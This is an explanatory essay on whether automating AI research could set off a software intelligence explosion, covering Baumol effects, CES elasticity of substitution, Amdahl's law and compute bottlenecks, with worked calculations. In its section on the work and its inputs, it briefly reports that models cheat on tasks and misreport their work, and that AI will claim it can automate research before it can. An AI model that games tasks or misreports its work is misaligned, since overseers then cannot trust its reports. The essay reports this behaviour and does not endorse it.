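# Baumol effects and complementary bottlenecks in automated AI research

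## The argument and the model of research behind it

AI research and development is the work of turning one generation of AI systems into a better one, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now hand a growing part of it to their own models. Economists usually argue that automating most of the tasks in a line of work speeds up the whole less than you would expect, because output comes to depend on whatever is still slow or scarce. One form of this pattern is the Baumol effect, in which essential activities that improve slowly take a growing share of cost and set the overall pace. In AI research, the likely candidates for the slow part are computing power for experiments, data, human approval and waiting time.

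If better AI produces better AI at an ever faster pace, several years of progress could happen within months, but if the slow parts of research hold back the rest, the speed-up from automation would run out.

### The work and its inputs

Research at an AI company starts with an idea, such as a cheaper way to train on long documents. Researchers write the code, test the change on a small model, read the results, and test it again on a larger one. Managers decide which of the changes that pass these tests go into the next big training run, which can take three months or more. The model is then evaluated and tuned further, and the process starts again with a new idea. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tried to list every task in this process. Its list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

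Cognitive labour is the thinking in AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. Computing power, or "compute", has three uses: experiment compute runs the tests, inference compute runs trained models, including those that work as researchers, and training compute goes into the models that a company releases. Another input is the data that models learn from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these inputs separately because any one of them could turn out to be the scarce one. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and the rest for experiments in a broad sense.

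Writers on the subject don't always make clear which kind of compute they mean. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the word for inference compute, while most writing about bigger models uses it for training compute. The dispute over bottlenecks is mainly about experiment compute.

The researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and so far they have mostly been right. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, collect the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, so writing code is much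 less than the whole job. Models still cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days. In October 2026, Epoch AI concluded that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

### The feedback loop

The case for acceleration rests on a feedback loop in which better AI does more and better research, which produces better AI. Much of the loop's strength would come from how many AI systems could do research at once, which Chan and colleagues roughly estimate. OpenAI alone can generate something like 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person eight hours. OpenAI's daily output would therefore equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies now employ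 thousands. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

A workforce of that size would speed up progress once. Progress then keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18. The first doubling therefore takes one researcher 2 months, the second takes two researchers 3 months, and the third takes four researchers 4.5 months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

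If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on. In theory, progress becomes infinite by month eight. The pace stays constant only if the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

### The equation

Economists describe the same race with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study growth in national productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software, among other fields. In slightly different notation it reads:

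dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of technology. For AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when the compute needed for a model of given capability halves. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves, E is research effort, and θ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ · A^(−β) · E^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes it only about 1.4 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for one another. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

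The exponent β measures how fast new improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size can keep A growing at the same percentage forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate the same team can achieve. A negative β would mean that every discovery makes the next one easier, but economists who have studied farming, semiconductors and other industries find the opposite.

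The ratio r = λ/β is called the "returns to research effort". If effort E grows by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate of efficiency A can stay constant only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as E. So r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

If AI does all the research and AI labour is the only input that matters, effort E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then a constant times A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and if r is exactly 1, it stays constant and progress is exponential. In the toy example, the sequence 2, 6, 18 corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and the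 sequence 2, 3, 4.5 to an r of about 1.7. Published estimates of r for branches of AI research are mostly somewhat above 1, with wide margins of error.

The step from A to E is open to some doubt. For gains in inference efficiency, it follows almost arithmetically, since models that need less compute can run as more copies. But gains in training efficiency improve the model's capability, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a proportional relationship for training efficiency too, and call the assumption "potentially questionable". The existing estimates of r for AI research are based on training efficiency.

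The value of r can also change over time. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses human population as a historical case of r above 1. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, because more people also meant more ideas for growing food. Any such process eventually runs into physical limits, r drops below 1, and the growth curve flattens into an S shape. Nobody can say with much confidence how far AI software is from its own limits.

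### What counts as a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI improves AI software, with the stock of computing hardware held fixed. Forethought popularised the term. Holding hardware fixed isolates the software feedback loop, though in reality companies would keep buying chips. It is also useful in practice to consider software separately, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better chips require factories and data centres that take years to build.

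Other authors define an intelligence explosion differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case, where the growth rate rises with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Their rough calibration suggests that the loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger. Tom Davidson of Forethought has used a threshold of at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on existing hardware.

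Progress can also be fast without accelerating. If full automation arrives when AI software is doubling every month, and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. The first five doublings take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is a fizzle by the definition, but the software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year, which Forethought compares with today's yearly gains from software, hardware and spending combined.

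### The bottleneck argument

All of this assumes that AI labour is the only input that matters. Chan and colleagues leave compute and data out of their equation "for simplicity", and the bottleneck argument starts by adding them back.

1. AI research needs several inputs: cognitive labour, experiment compute, training compute, data, and some human decisions.
2. The inputs are complements. Beyond some point, more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another, is below 1.
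3. At least one of the inputs cannot grow quickly.
4. The ceiling that this leaves is low. The ceiling is the greatest speed-up possible when one input grows without limit and the others stay fixed.

Therefore, automating most of the tasks in AI research yields a limited and temporary speed-up.

A working researcher might argue that machine learning is an empirical subject, so you have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works, and experiments take chips. Millions of tireless AI researchers could design better experiments and waste fewer of them, but they would eventually have to wait for the same chips.

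*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) replaces E with a combination of experiment compute and cognitive labour. If the two are complements and compute stays fixed, effort can rise only so far, however many AI researchers are added. A should then grow explosively only if β is negative. But if β were negative, a human team of constant size would have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

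The speedup in the argument's conclusion is temporary because β is positive. Suppose λ and β both equal 1 and algorithmic efficiency initially triples every year, the figure that Cunningham and colleagues use. If automation raises research effort tenfold and effort cannot rise further after that, efficiency at first grows ten times as fast as before. After about ten months it has risen tenfold, which would have taken just over two years at the old pace. By then the growth rate is back where it started, and it keeps falling.

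Premises 1 to 3, with a positive β, are enough to rule out endless acceleration, but they do not imply that the speed-up is small. The loop would eventually stop whether the ceiling was three times today's pace or a hundred times, but the world would look very different in each case. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about premise 4.

The argument also works with tasks in place of inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many complementary tasks. Better technology keeps shrinking the share that only humans can do but never brings it to zero. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does half the work a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job goes only about twice as fast.

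### Who presses it and who resists

The argument fits naturally within growth economics. Charles Jones, who also wrote down the equation, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. On this view, growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links, so the large gains come late. Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a similar case from the record of American industry in *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

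Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, makes one of the sharpest cases that limited compute could hold back automated AI research. They know of no good estimate of how strongly compute and insight complement each other in AI research, so they use a figure from US manufacturing as an example. With that figure, they find that a software-only explosion would die out before efficiency had risen tenfold.

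The main opposition to this argument comes from Forethought. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson accepts that compute is the best objection but attacks premises 2 and 4. He argues that factory data are a poor guide to research, that more efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, and that a ceiling below ten times today's pace is implausible. He also cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. They asked eight AI researchers how much faster the field would move if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company, rather than the median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they address the effect of better researchers, which AI may also provide and which the manufacturing data don't capture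 because they count only the number of workers.

Even so, those who resist the argument are uncertain. Forethought gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone sustains acceleration, leaving aside human choices to slow down. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. For his own 100,000-fold threshold, Davidson gives 10 to 40% after accounting for compute bottlenecks, and he finds it hard to tell whether he and Epoch really disagree on the overall conclusion.

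## The Baumol effect when most research tasks are automated

The Baumol effect is named after William Baumol, a Princeton economist who wanted to explain why American cities kept running short of money. His paper *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) split the economy into two sectors. In the progressive sector, which includes most manufacturing, customers don't care how many hours of work went into a product such as an air conditioner, and output per hour grows at a steady rate r. In the stagnant sector, output per hour stays constant because the work is itself what the customer pays for, as in teaching, where parents care how many pupils share a teacher.

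Baumol's own example was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labour in any century. The more famous example is a Beethoven string quartet, whose four musicians need as much time as they did two hundred years ago but earn modern wages. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* explains that otherwise the cellist might leave music for a better-paying job. Helland and Tabarrok (2019) calculated that a performance of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 takes 2.66 hours of labour, worth $70.33 at 2010 wages. Measured by the other goods people gave up for it, the performance was 23 times more expensive in 2010 than in 1826. Helland and Tabarrok dislike the usual name, "cost disease", since concerts became expensive only because people got much better at making everything else.

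What happens next depends on the buyers. If they spend money on concerts and factory goods in a constant ratio, they hear fewer and fewer concerts for each factory good they buy, and cost shares don't move. But suppose they want the two outputs in fixed proportions. Workers then have to keep moving from the factories into the stagnant sector, and Baumol showed that total output grows at the rate

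r / (1 + K·e^(rt))

where t is time and K is the number of stagnant-sector workers per factory worker at the start. The term 1/(1 + K·e^(rt)) is the share of workers still in the factories, so growth is r times that share.

Suppose half the workers start in each sector and factory productivity grows 4% a year. At first the economy grows 2% a year. After 55 years factory workers are nine times as productive, but nine out of ten workers are in the stagnant sector and growth has fallen to 0.4%. Output keeps rising but never quite reaches twice its starting level, because the stagnant sector can at most double its workforce. If only a tenth of the workers had started in the stagnant sector, output could have risen almost tenfold.

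There is some evidence of the effect in American data. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, cited in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, found that uneven innovation across sectors slowed overall productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

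Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth in American business up to 2023 would have disappeared. I wouldn't rely on the exact number, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in which decade and assumed a σ of 0.3. With a σ of 0.1, the loss is 57%.

### From sectors to research tasks

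In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied Baumol's argument to the production of ideas.

They treat research as a large number of tasks whose outputs combine in a CES function, a formula in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs, and they set σ below 1. Machines do a share α of the tasks and people do the rest. As the economy grows, machines become more and more plentiful relative to researchers, until extra machinery stops mattering and only the human tasks hold progress back. Research effort E is then proportional to

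(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) · S

where S is the number of human researchers. If α rises once and then stays put, the effect is the same as a one-off increase in the number of researchers, so the speed-up is temporary.

Aghion and colleagues argue that if σ were above 1, researchers would not be a necessary input, and adding ordinary machines would be enough to make growth explode under fairly general conditions, with no new automation. Partly for this reason, they take σ below 1 as the natural case.

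The slow task need not be one that people do. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have improved only modestly and face physical limits on how much heat they can turn into work. Even if a superintelligence did most tasks infinitely fast, output would still depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". In AI research, that could be an experiment that needs thousands of chips for a month, even after AI has replaced all human researchers.

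### Costs, running time and complementarity

The Baumol effect, complementarity and Amdahl's law are easy to confuse. Complementarity describes how inputs combine at a given moment and doesn't by itself determine how costs change. If coding and experiments are complements and both become ten times faster, research becomes ten times faster and cost shares stay the same. The Baumol effect occurs when complementary tasks improve at different speeds, so that the slow ones take up a growing share of the budget. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, were above 1, uneven progress would shift spending towards the fast tasks instead.

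Amdahl's law is about time. Gene Amdahl was a computer designer at IBM who doubted that engineers could get much more speed by linking many processors together. Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), noted that about 40% of the instructions in a typical job were data housekeeping, which seemed to have to run one step after another. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He concluded that the housekeeping alone would limit a computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. The formula that now carries his name does not appear in the paper. If a share s of the running time can't be shortened and the rest runs N times faster, the whole job runs

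1 / (s + (1−s)/N)

times faster. With s at 20% and N without limit, that is five times.

A research project might take ten weeks, with nine spent on coding and analysis and one spent waiting for a manager to approve a training run. If AI does the nine weeks of work instantly, the project takes one week, and waiting for the manager accounts for all of the time but almost none of the cost. Conversely, a lab could spend most of its budget on a few senior researchers who never delay a project. So you can't tell from a step's growing cost share whether that step is delaying the work.

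### Nine tasks out of ten at unlimited speed

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, with ten on each of ten equally important tasks. AI takes over nine of the tasks and does them at unlimited speed, so α is 0.9. How much faster the lab's research can go depends on σ and on what the ninety displaced researchers do next.

Research effort is the CES function

E = [average of x^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

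where x is the output of a task, set to 1 at the start. E is therefore also 1 at the start. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The tasks that AI does without limit therefore drop out of the average, and the rest have a combined weight of 1−α:

E = [(1−α) · x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)) · x

If the ninety researchers leave, ten people go on doing the last task as before, x stays at 1, and the ceiling is (1−α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). If all ninety join the last task instead, a hundred people do what ten did, and x rises to 1/(1−α), which is 10. Multiplying the first ceiling by this x gives (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), the expression Aghion and colleagues arrived at.

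| σ | Ceiling if the freed researchers leave | Ceiling if they all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | about 37 | about 370 |

At σ = 0 the tasks combine in fixed proportions, so doing nine of them infinitely fast is useless by itself. All of the gain comes from the extra people working on the tenth. At σ = 0.5 the abundant fast work also contributes to the gain, perhaps because unlimited analysis lets the lab learn more from each experiment and run fewer of them.

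These figures are ceilings on effort, and progress may rise by less. If researchers duplicate enough of each other's work that λ is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in effort speeds up progress only tenfold. The figures also assume that the last tenth of the work stays unautomated. If AI kept taking over parts of it, the ceiling would keep rising.

Moving the replaced researchers to the remaining tasks multiplies the ceiling by 1/(1−α), whatever σ is. That factor is 10 when AI does 90% of the tasks and 100 when it does 99%, so whether those researchers can do the remaining work matters more as AI does more. If the last task is checking results, most of them probably can. If it is research taste, maybe a third of them can, which puts 40 people on the task instead of 100 and gives a ceiling of 40 at σ = 0.5. If the last task is waiting for chips to finish an experiment, extra people don't help, and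 the ceiling stays where it was without the move. The lab could spend the ninety salaries on more chips, but a software intelligence explosion by definition has a fixed stock of chips, so the lab would only be taking them from someone else.

Published estimates differ in whether they let workers move to the tasks that remain, which is easy to miss when comparing them. Baumol lets workers move freely into the slow sector. Jones and Tonetti keep everyone in place when they estimate the effect of machines doing a third of the economy's work, all of it cognitive, with infinite productivity. With σ at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. For a future in which 5% of tasks always need people, they give the gain from automating the rest as 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 times at the same σ. If people had done all the tasks beforehand and then moved to the last 5%, the formula with reassignment would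 give about 72 times.

The higher ceiling is also harder to approach. Suppose AI does its nine tasks a hundred times as fast as people did, and σ is 0.5. If nobody is reassigned, research effort rises 9.2 times, close to the limit of 10. If everyone is reassigned to the last task, it rises about 53 times, just over half the limit of 100. The last task now gets done ten times as fast, so the speed of the other nine also starts to hold the lab back.

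Amdahl's formula also gives 10 for this example, matching two entries in the table. The case of σ = 0 with reassignment works like Amdahl's computer, which does its steps in fixed proportions and spends its time on the slow step once the fast ones are done. The case of σ = 0.5 without reassignment gives the same answer because task outputs then combine by the harmonic mean, as speeds do in Amdahl's law. Citing Amdahl's law therefore doesn't imply a particular value of σ.

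### The marginal returns to intelligence

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggested in 2024 that people should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what limits progress once intelligence is abundant. Benjamin Jones (2025) built a model to answer this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In the model, a lab divides a fixed budget between people and machines to get the fastest progress. Machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The gain from better AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which is σ in different notation.

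He finds that when machines get slightly better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by the size of that improvement times machines' share of research spending. That share is about a third in American and OECD statistics, so a 1% improvement speeds up progress by about 0.33%. Even this is probably too high for AI, because much of the non-salary spending pays for buildings and materials.

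At σ = 0.5, making machines infinitely productive at everything they now do would speed up progress by a factor of only 2.25, or 1.44 if AI accounts for just half of the machine tasks. Much larger speedups require AI to also take over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, the maximum speedup is 4 times if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks and 225 times if it takes over 90%.

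The 225 corresponds to the 100 in the table, which is the case with reassignment, because the lab in this model moves its money to wherever it is most useful. The 225 is 2.25 times larger because the lab also starts with machines that take a third of its budget, and these become infinitely productive.

He then asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, his definition of "transformative" AI. With σ at 0.5, AI has to take over roughly half of the human tasks before this is possible. If it takes over 60%, the machines have to be about 100 times more productive than today's, and if it takes over 80%, about 10 times. Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of brilliant AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If more than half of the human tasks were beyond their abilities, they could not deliver the tenfold speed-up, however many there were.

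It is less clear how far this carries over to AI research. The value of 0.5 is Ahmadpoor and Jones's median estimate across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They looked at differences between people on a team, so the estimate may not hold for machines. The model also takes wages and machine prices as given, on the grounds that research and development is only about 3% of the economy. But in AI, a handful of companies compete for the same researchers and chips. If a lab automates 90% of its tasks and spends the savings on the few people with good research taste, it may mostly raise their pay and get few extra hours of their work. The result would then move towards the lower ceiling.

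Benjamin Jones expects the biggest gains in fields where nearly all of the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. He expects modest gains where experiments are a large part of the work, as in drug development. AI research involves a good deal of both thinking and experiments.

He suggests using AI benchmarks to measure the share of tasks that AI can do. One benchmark, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best AI system in 2025 scored 21%. If AI could do 21% of the human tasks in research, his formula would give a ceiling of about 3.6 times. The ceiling would be about 14 times at 60% and 225 times at 90%, so the measurement matters more as the share rises. But PaperBench only covers replication, not choosing which question to study, which may be one of the last tasks people hand over.

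## The elasticity of substitution and the ceiling it sets

The elasticity of substitution (σ) between research tasks determines how much a few unautomated tasks hold back the rest. The dispute over compute is about a different σ, the one between cognitive labour and experiment compute, which determines whether research has a ceiling when compute is fixed.

### What σ measures

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1% and the producer keeps costs as low as possible. For example, a removal firm needs movers and vans. If movers' wages rise 10% relative to the price of hiring a van, the firm will probably use more vans per mover, perhaps by sending out two half-full vans instead of paying people to pack one tightly. If the number of vans per mover rises by 5%, σ is about 0.5, and if it rises by 20%, σ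 is about 2.

The elasticity of substitution also determines how much extra movers help when there is only one van. A third and a fourth mover shorten the loading, and a tenth might help on a narrow staircase. But the van still has to drive to the new house and back, and adding movers doesn't make it drive faster.

### The formula and its limit

With compute and cognitive labour as the inputs, the CES function is

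F = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

F is research effort, which replaces E in the equation for progress. K is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. If you measure both inputs relative to what a lab has today, K, L and F all start at 1, and F is how many times faster research goes when λ is 1.

Some authors report σ, as Whitfill and Wu do, and others report ρ, as Tom Davidson does in his note for Forethought. The two are related by σ = 1/(1−ρ), so a ρ of −1 is a σ of 0.5, a ρ of 0 is a σ of 1, and a ρ of 0.5 is a σ of 2.

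The ceiling arises just as it did for research tasks. When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and only the compute term is left. At ρ = −1 with equal weights, the formula becomes F = 2/(1/K + 1/L), so a thousand times more labour brings F to just under 2. For any negative ρ, the ceiling is

γ^(1/ρ), or equivalently (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)).

This is the earlier ceiling without reassignment, with compute's weight γ in place of the unautomated share 1−α.

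When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ · L^(1−γ). It has no ceiling, but extra labour still has diminishing returns. With equal weights, research speeds up with the square root of labour, so a tenfold speed-up takes a hundred times as many researchers. When σ is above 1, the labour term grows without limit and eventually far exceeds the compute term. At σ = 2 with the same weights, a thousand times more labour makes research about 266 times faster, and the speed-up would still be about 250 times with no experiment compute at all.

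### How fast research could go

The table shows the speed-up from adding cognitive labour while compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs.

| ρ | σ | 2 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
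| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The ceiling becomes extremely sensitive to σ as σ approaches 1. Increasing σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, and an error of that size in σ would be good precision even for an ordinary industry.

Such precision is hard to get, as the column for a doubling shows. When labour doubles, research goes 1.38 times as fast if the ceiling is about 6 and 1.41 times as fast if there is no ceiling. Davidson points out that studies of σ often use data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists like it largely because its mathematics is convenient.

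For the next few years, the finite columns probably matter more than the ceilings. Chan and colleagues put OpenAI's potential AI workforce very roughly at 20 million researchers. For a lab with 2,000 human researchers, that would be 10,000 times as much labour. Research would go about 5 times as fast at ρ = −0.4, 15 times at −0.2, and 100 times at 0. Davidson concludes that the difference between −0.2 and 0 isn't large until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems a little high, since with 1,000 times the labour, research already goes about 32 times as fast at 0 and 10 times as fast at −0.2.

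### The weight on compute

Most discussions focus on σ and set the weights equal with little comment, but the weight on compute can change the ceiling as much as σ can.

| ρ | Ceiling if compute's weight is 0.3 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.2 | about 410 | 32 | 7.6 |

In these units, γ is the percentage by which research speeds up today when a lab gets 1% more experiment compute. If labs spend sensibly in competitive markets, γ should also equal compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use this reasoning to put γ between 0.59 and 0.75, with a central value of 0.67. At ρ = −0.4, their range gives a ceiling between about 2 and 3.7, well below the 6 that Davidson gets from equal weights.

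They call the share a guess, and the reasoning behind it is open to question. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so its prices are hardly competitive, and a lab short of good researchers can't always hire more at the going wage. The case for equal weights is looser still. AI companies pay top researchers enormous salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more chips. Both inputs are evidently valuable, but the share could still be well above or below 0.5.

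### When progress can explode

Whitfill and Wu put the CES function F into the equation for progress and assume that AI systems can fully replace human researchers. If one AI researcher takes c units of inference compute to run, cognitive labour is the human staff plus A·K_inf/c, where K_inf is the stock of inference compute. Since K_inf is fixed, labour eventually grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is θ · A^(−β) · F^λ, so whether this rate keeps rising depends on how F responds to A.

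If σ is above 1, F eventually grows in proportion to labour, and therefore to A. Progress then explodes if r is above 1, as in the simple model without compute.

If σ equals 1, F grows only as A^(1−γ), so λ must be multiplied by labour's weight, 1−γ, and the condition becomes (1−γ)·r > 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2, and with a compute weight of 2/3 it must be above 3. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI since late 2022 give an r of about 0.96, which falls to about 0.32 with a compute weight of 2/3. Their other estimates of r, based on counts of published papers, are above 1 but also fall below it after the same correction.

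If σ is below 1, F levels off at its ceiling, and only A^(−β) can still change the growth rate. That rate can then keep rising only if β is negative, which is unlikely.

These conditions describe the very long run, which makes the boundary at σ = 1 look sharper than it is. At σ = 0.99 with equal weights, they rule out an explosion, but the ceiling is about 6 × 10²⁹, and AI software would reach physical limits long before that. So a σ slightly below 1 is, by itself, weak evidence against an explosion in practice.

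A more useful condition is that progress accelerates as long as r times labour's current share is above 1. Labour's share is the percentage by which research speeds up when labour grows by 1%. It starts at 1−γ and stays there if σ is 1, but if σ is below 1 it falls as the number of AI researchers grows and the stock of chips stays fixed.

This gives one way to make sense of Epoch AI's claim that a software-only explosion would fizzle before a tenfold gain in efficiency if σ were 0.7, the manufacturing figure. Erdil and Barnett don't show the calculation, and Davidson wasn't sure how they reached it. Suppose the weights are equal, labour grows in proportion to A from its present level, and r is 3. Labour's share falls from a half to a third by the time A has risen about fivefold, and acceleration stops there. Acceleration would continue past a tenfold gain only if r were above about 3.7, and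 it would never start if r were 2 or less. So the claim holds for most published values of r, though it depends on the equal weights as well as on σ.

A sudden influx of AI researchers makes further acceleration harder. If ρ is −0.2 and labour jumps a thousandfold when AI takes over the work, research immediately goes about ten times faster. But labour's share drops from a half to a fifth, so the pace keeps rising only if r is above 5. At ρ = −0.4, r would have to be above about 17. On these numbers, automation would speed research up sharply, then the pace would gradually slow. Forethought's estimate that an explosion is about as likely as not assumes a ρ of 0, which Davidson himself thinks is probably a bit too high.

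This ceiling doesn't apply directly to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because its σ measures substitution between research tasks and its model leaves out experiment compute. An explosion is still possible at the σ of 0.61 it uses, because the share of tasks only humans can do keeps shrinking. In Whitfill and Wu's case, by contrast, the scarce input is a stock of chips that software can't enlarge.

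### The abacus objection

Davidson's low ceilings are calculated from the mix of chips and people that labs have now. Critics of the approach applied the same calculation to an imaginary AI company with today's staff, whose only computing equipment is one person with an abacus. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, an unlimited supply of modern chips would make research there less than six times faster. This is absurd, since a modern chip does around 10^15 calculations a second and the person with the abacus manages perhaps one every ten seconds.

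The objection also applies in reverse. If a single, rather slow researcher, Bob, had all of today's chips, the same calculation would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress at most six times as fast as Bob alone. But today's labs already make progress far more than six times as fast as Bob would.

The mistake in both cases is in the weights. At the abacus company, another programmer would be almost worthless and a second abacus would be very valuable, so the weight on compute should be close to 1. If you start with equal weights in today's world, keep ρ at −0.4 and cut compute by a factor of 10^16, compute's weight rises under the formula to more than 0.999999. Returning from there to modern chips speeds up research by a factor of about 10^15, which is a sensible answer. A CES ceiling is therefore meaningful only with evidence about how much each input is worth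 at the starting point.

Correcting the weights doesn't fully answer the objection, because the history of AI looks a little like the abacus story. Between 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by roughly 8 orders of magnitude, while the number of people working at the frontier grew by perhaps 4 orders of magnitude. If ρ is −0.4 and the weights are equal now, then compute's weight in 2012 was about 98%, and doubling the number of researchers would have sped up the field by less than 2%, which hardly anyone who remembers the period would believe.

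This argument persuaded Davidson to move further towards a ρ above −0.2. But it is much weaker if the scarce input is large experiments instead of raw compute, because frontier models have also grown and the number of large experiments a lab can run has changed much less.

### Is a low maximum believable?

Davidson also infers σ from the ceiling. He considers what would happen if trillions of the best possible AI researchers arrived at a lab today, with no new chips. He finds it implausible that progress would be less than ten times faster, and somewhat implausible that it would be less than thirty times faster. With equal weights, a ceiling of at least ten means that ρ is above −0.3, and a ceiling of thirty puts it near −0.2. He has heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, and nearly all of them imply ceilings he finds implausibly low. His own best guess is between −0.2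 and 0.

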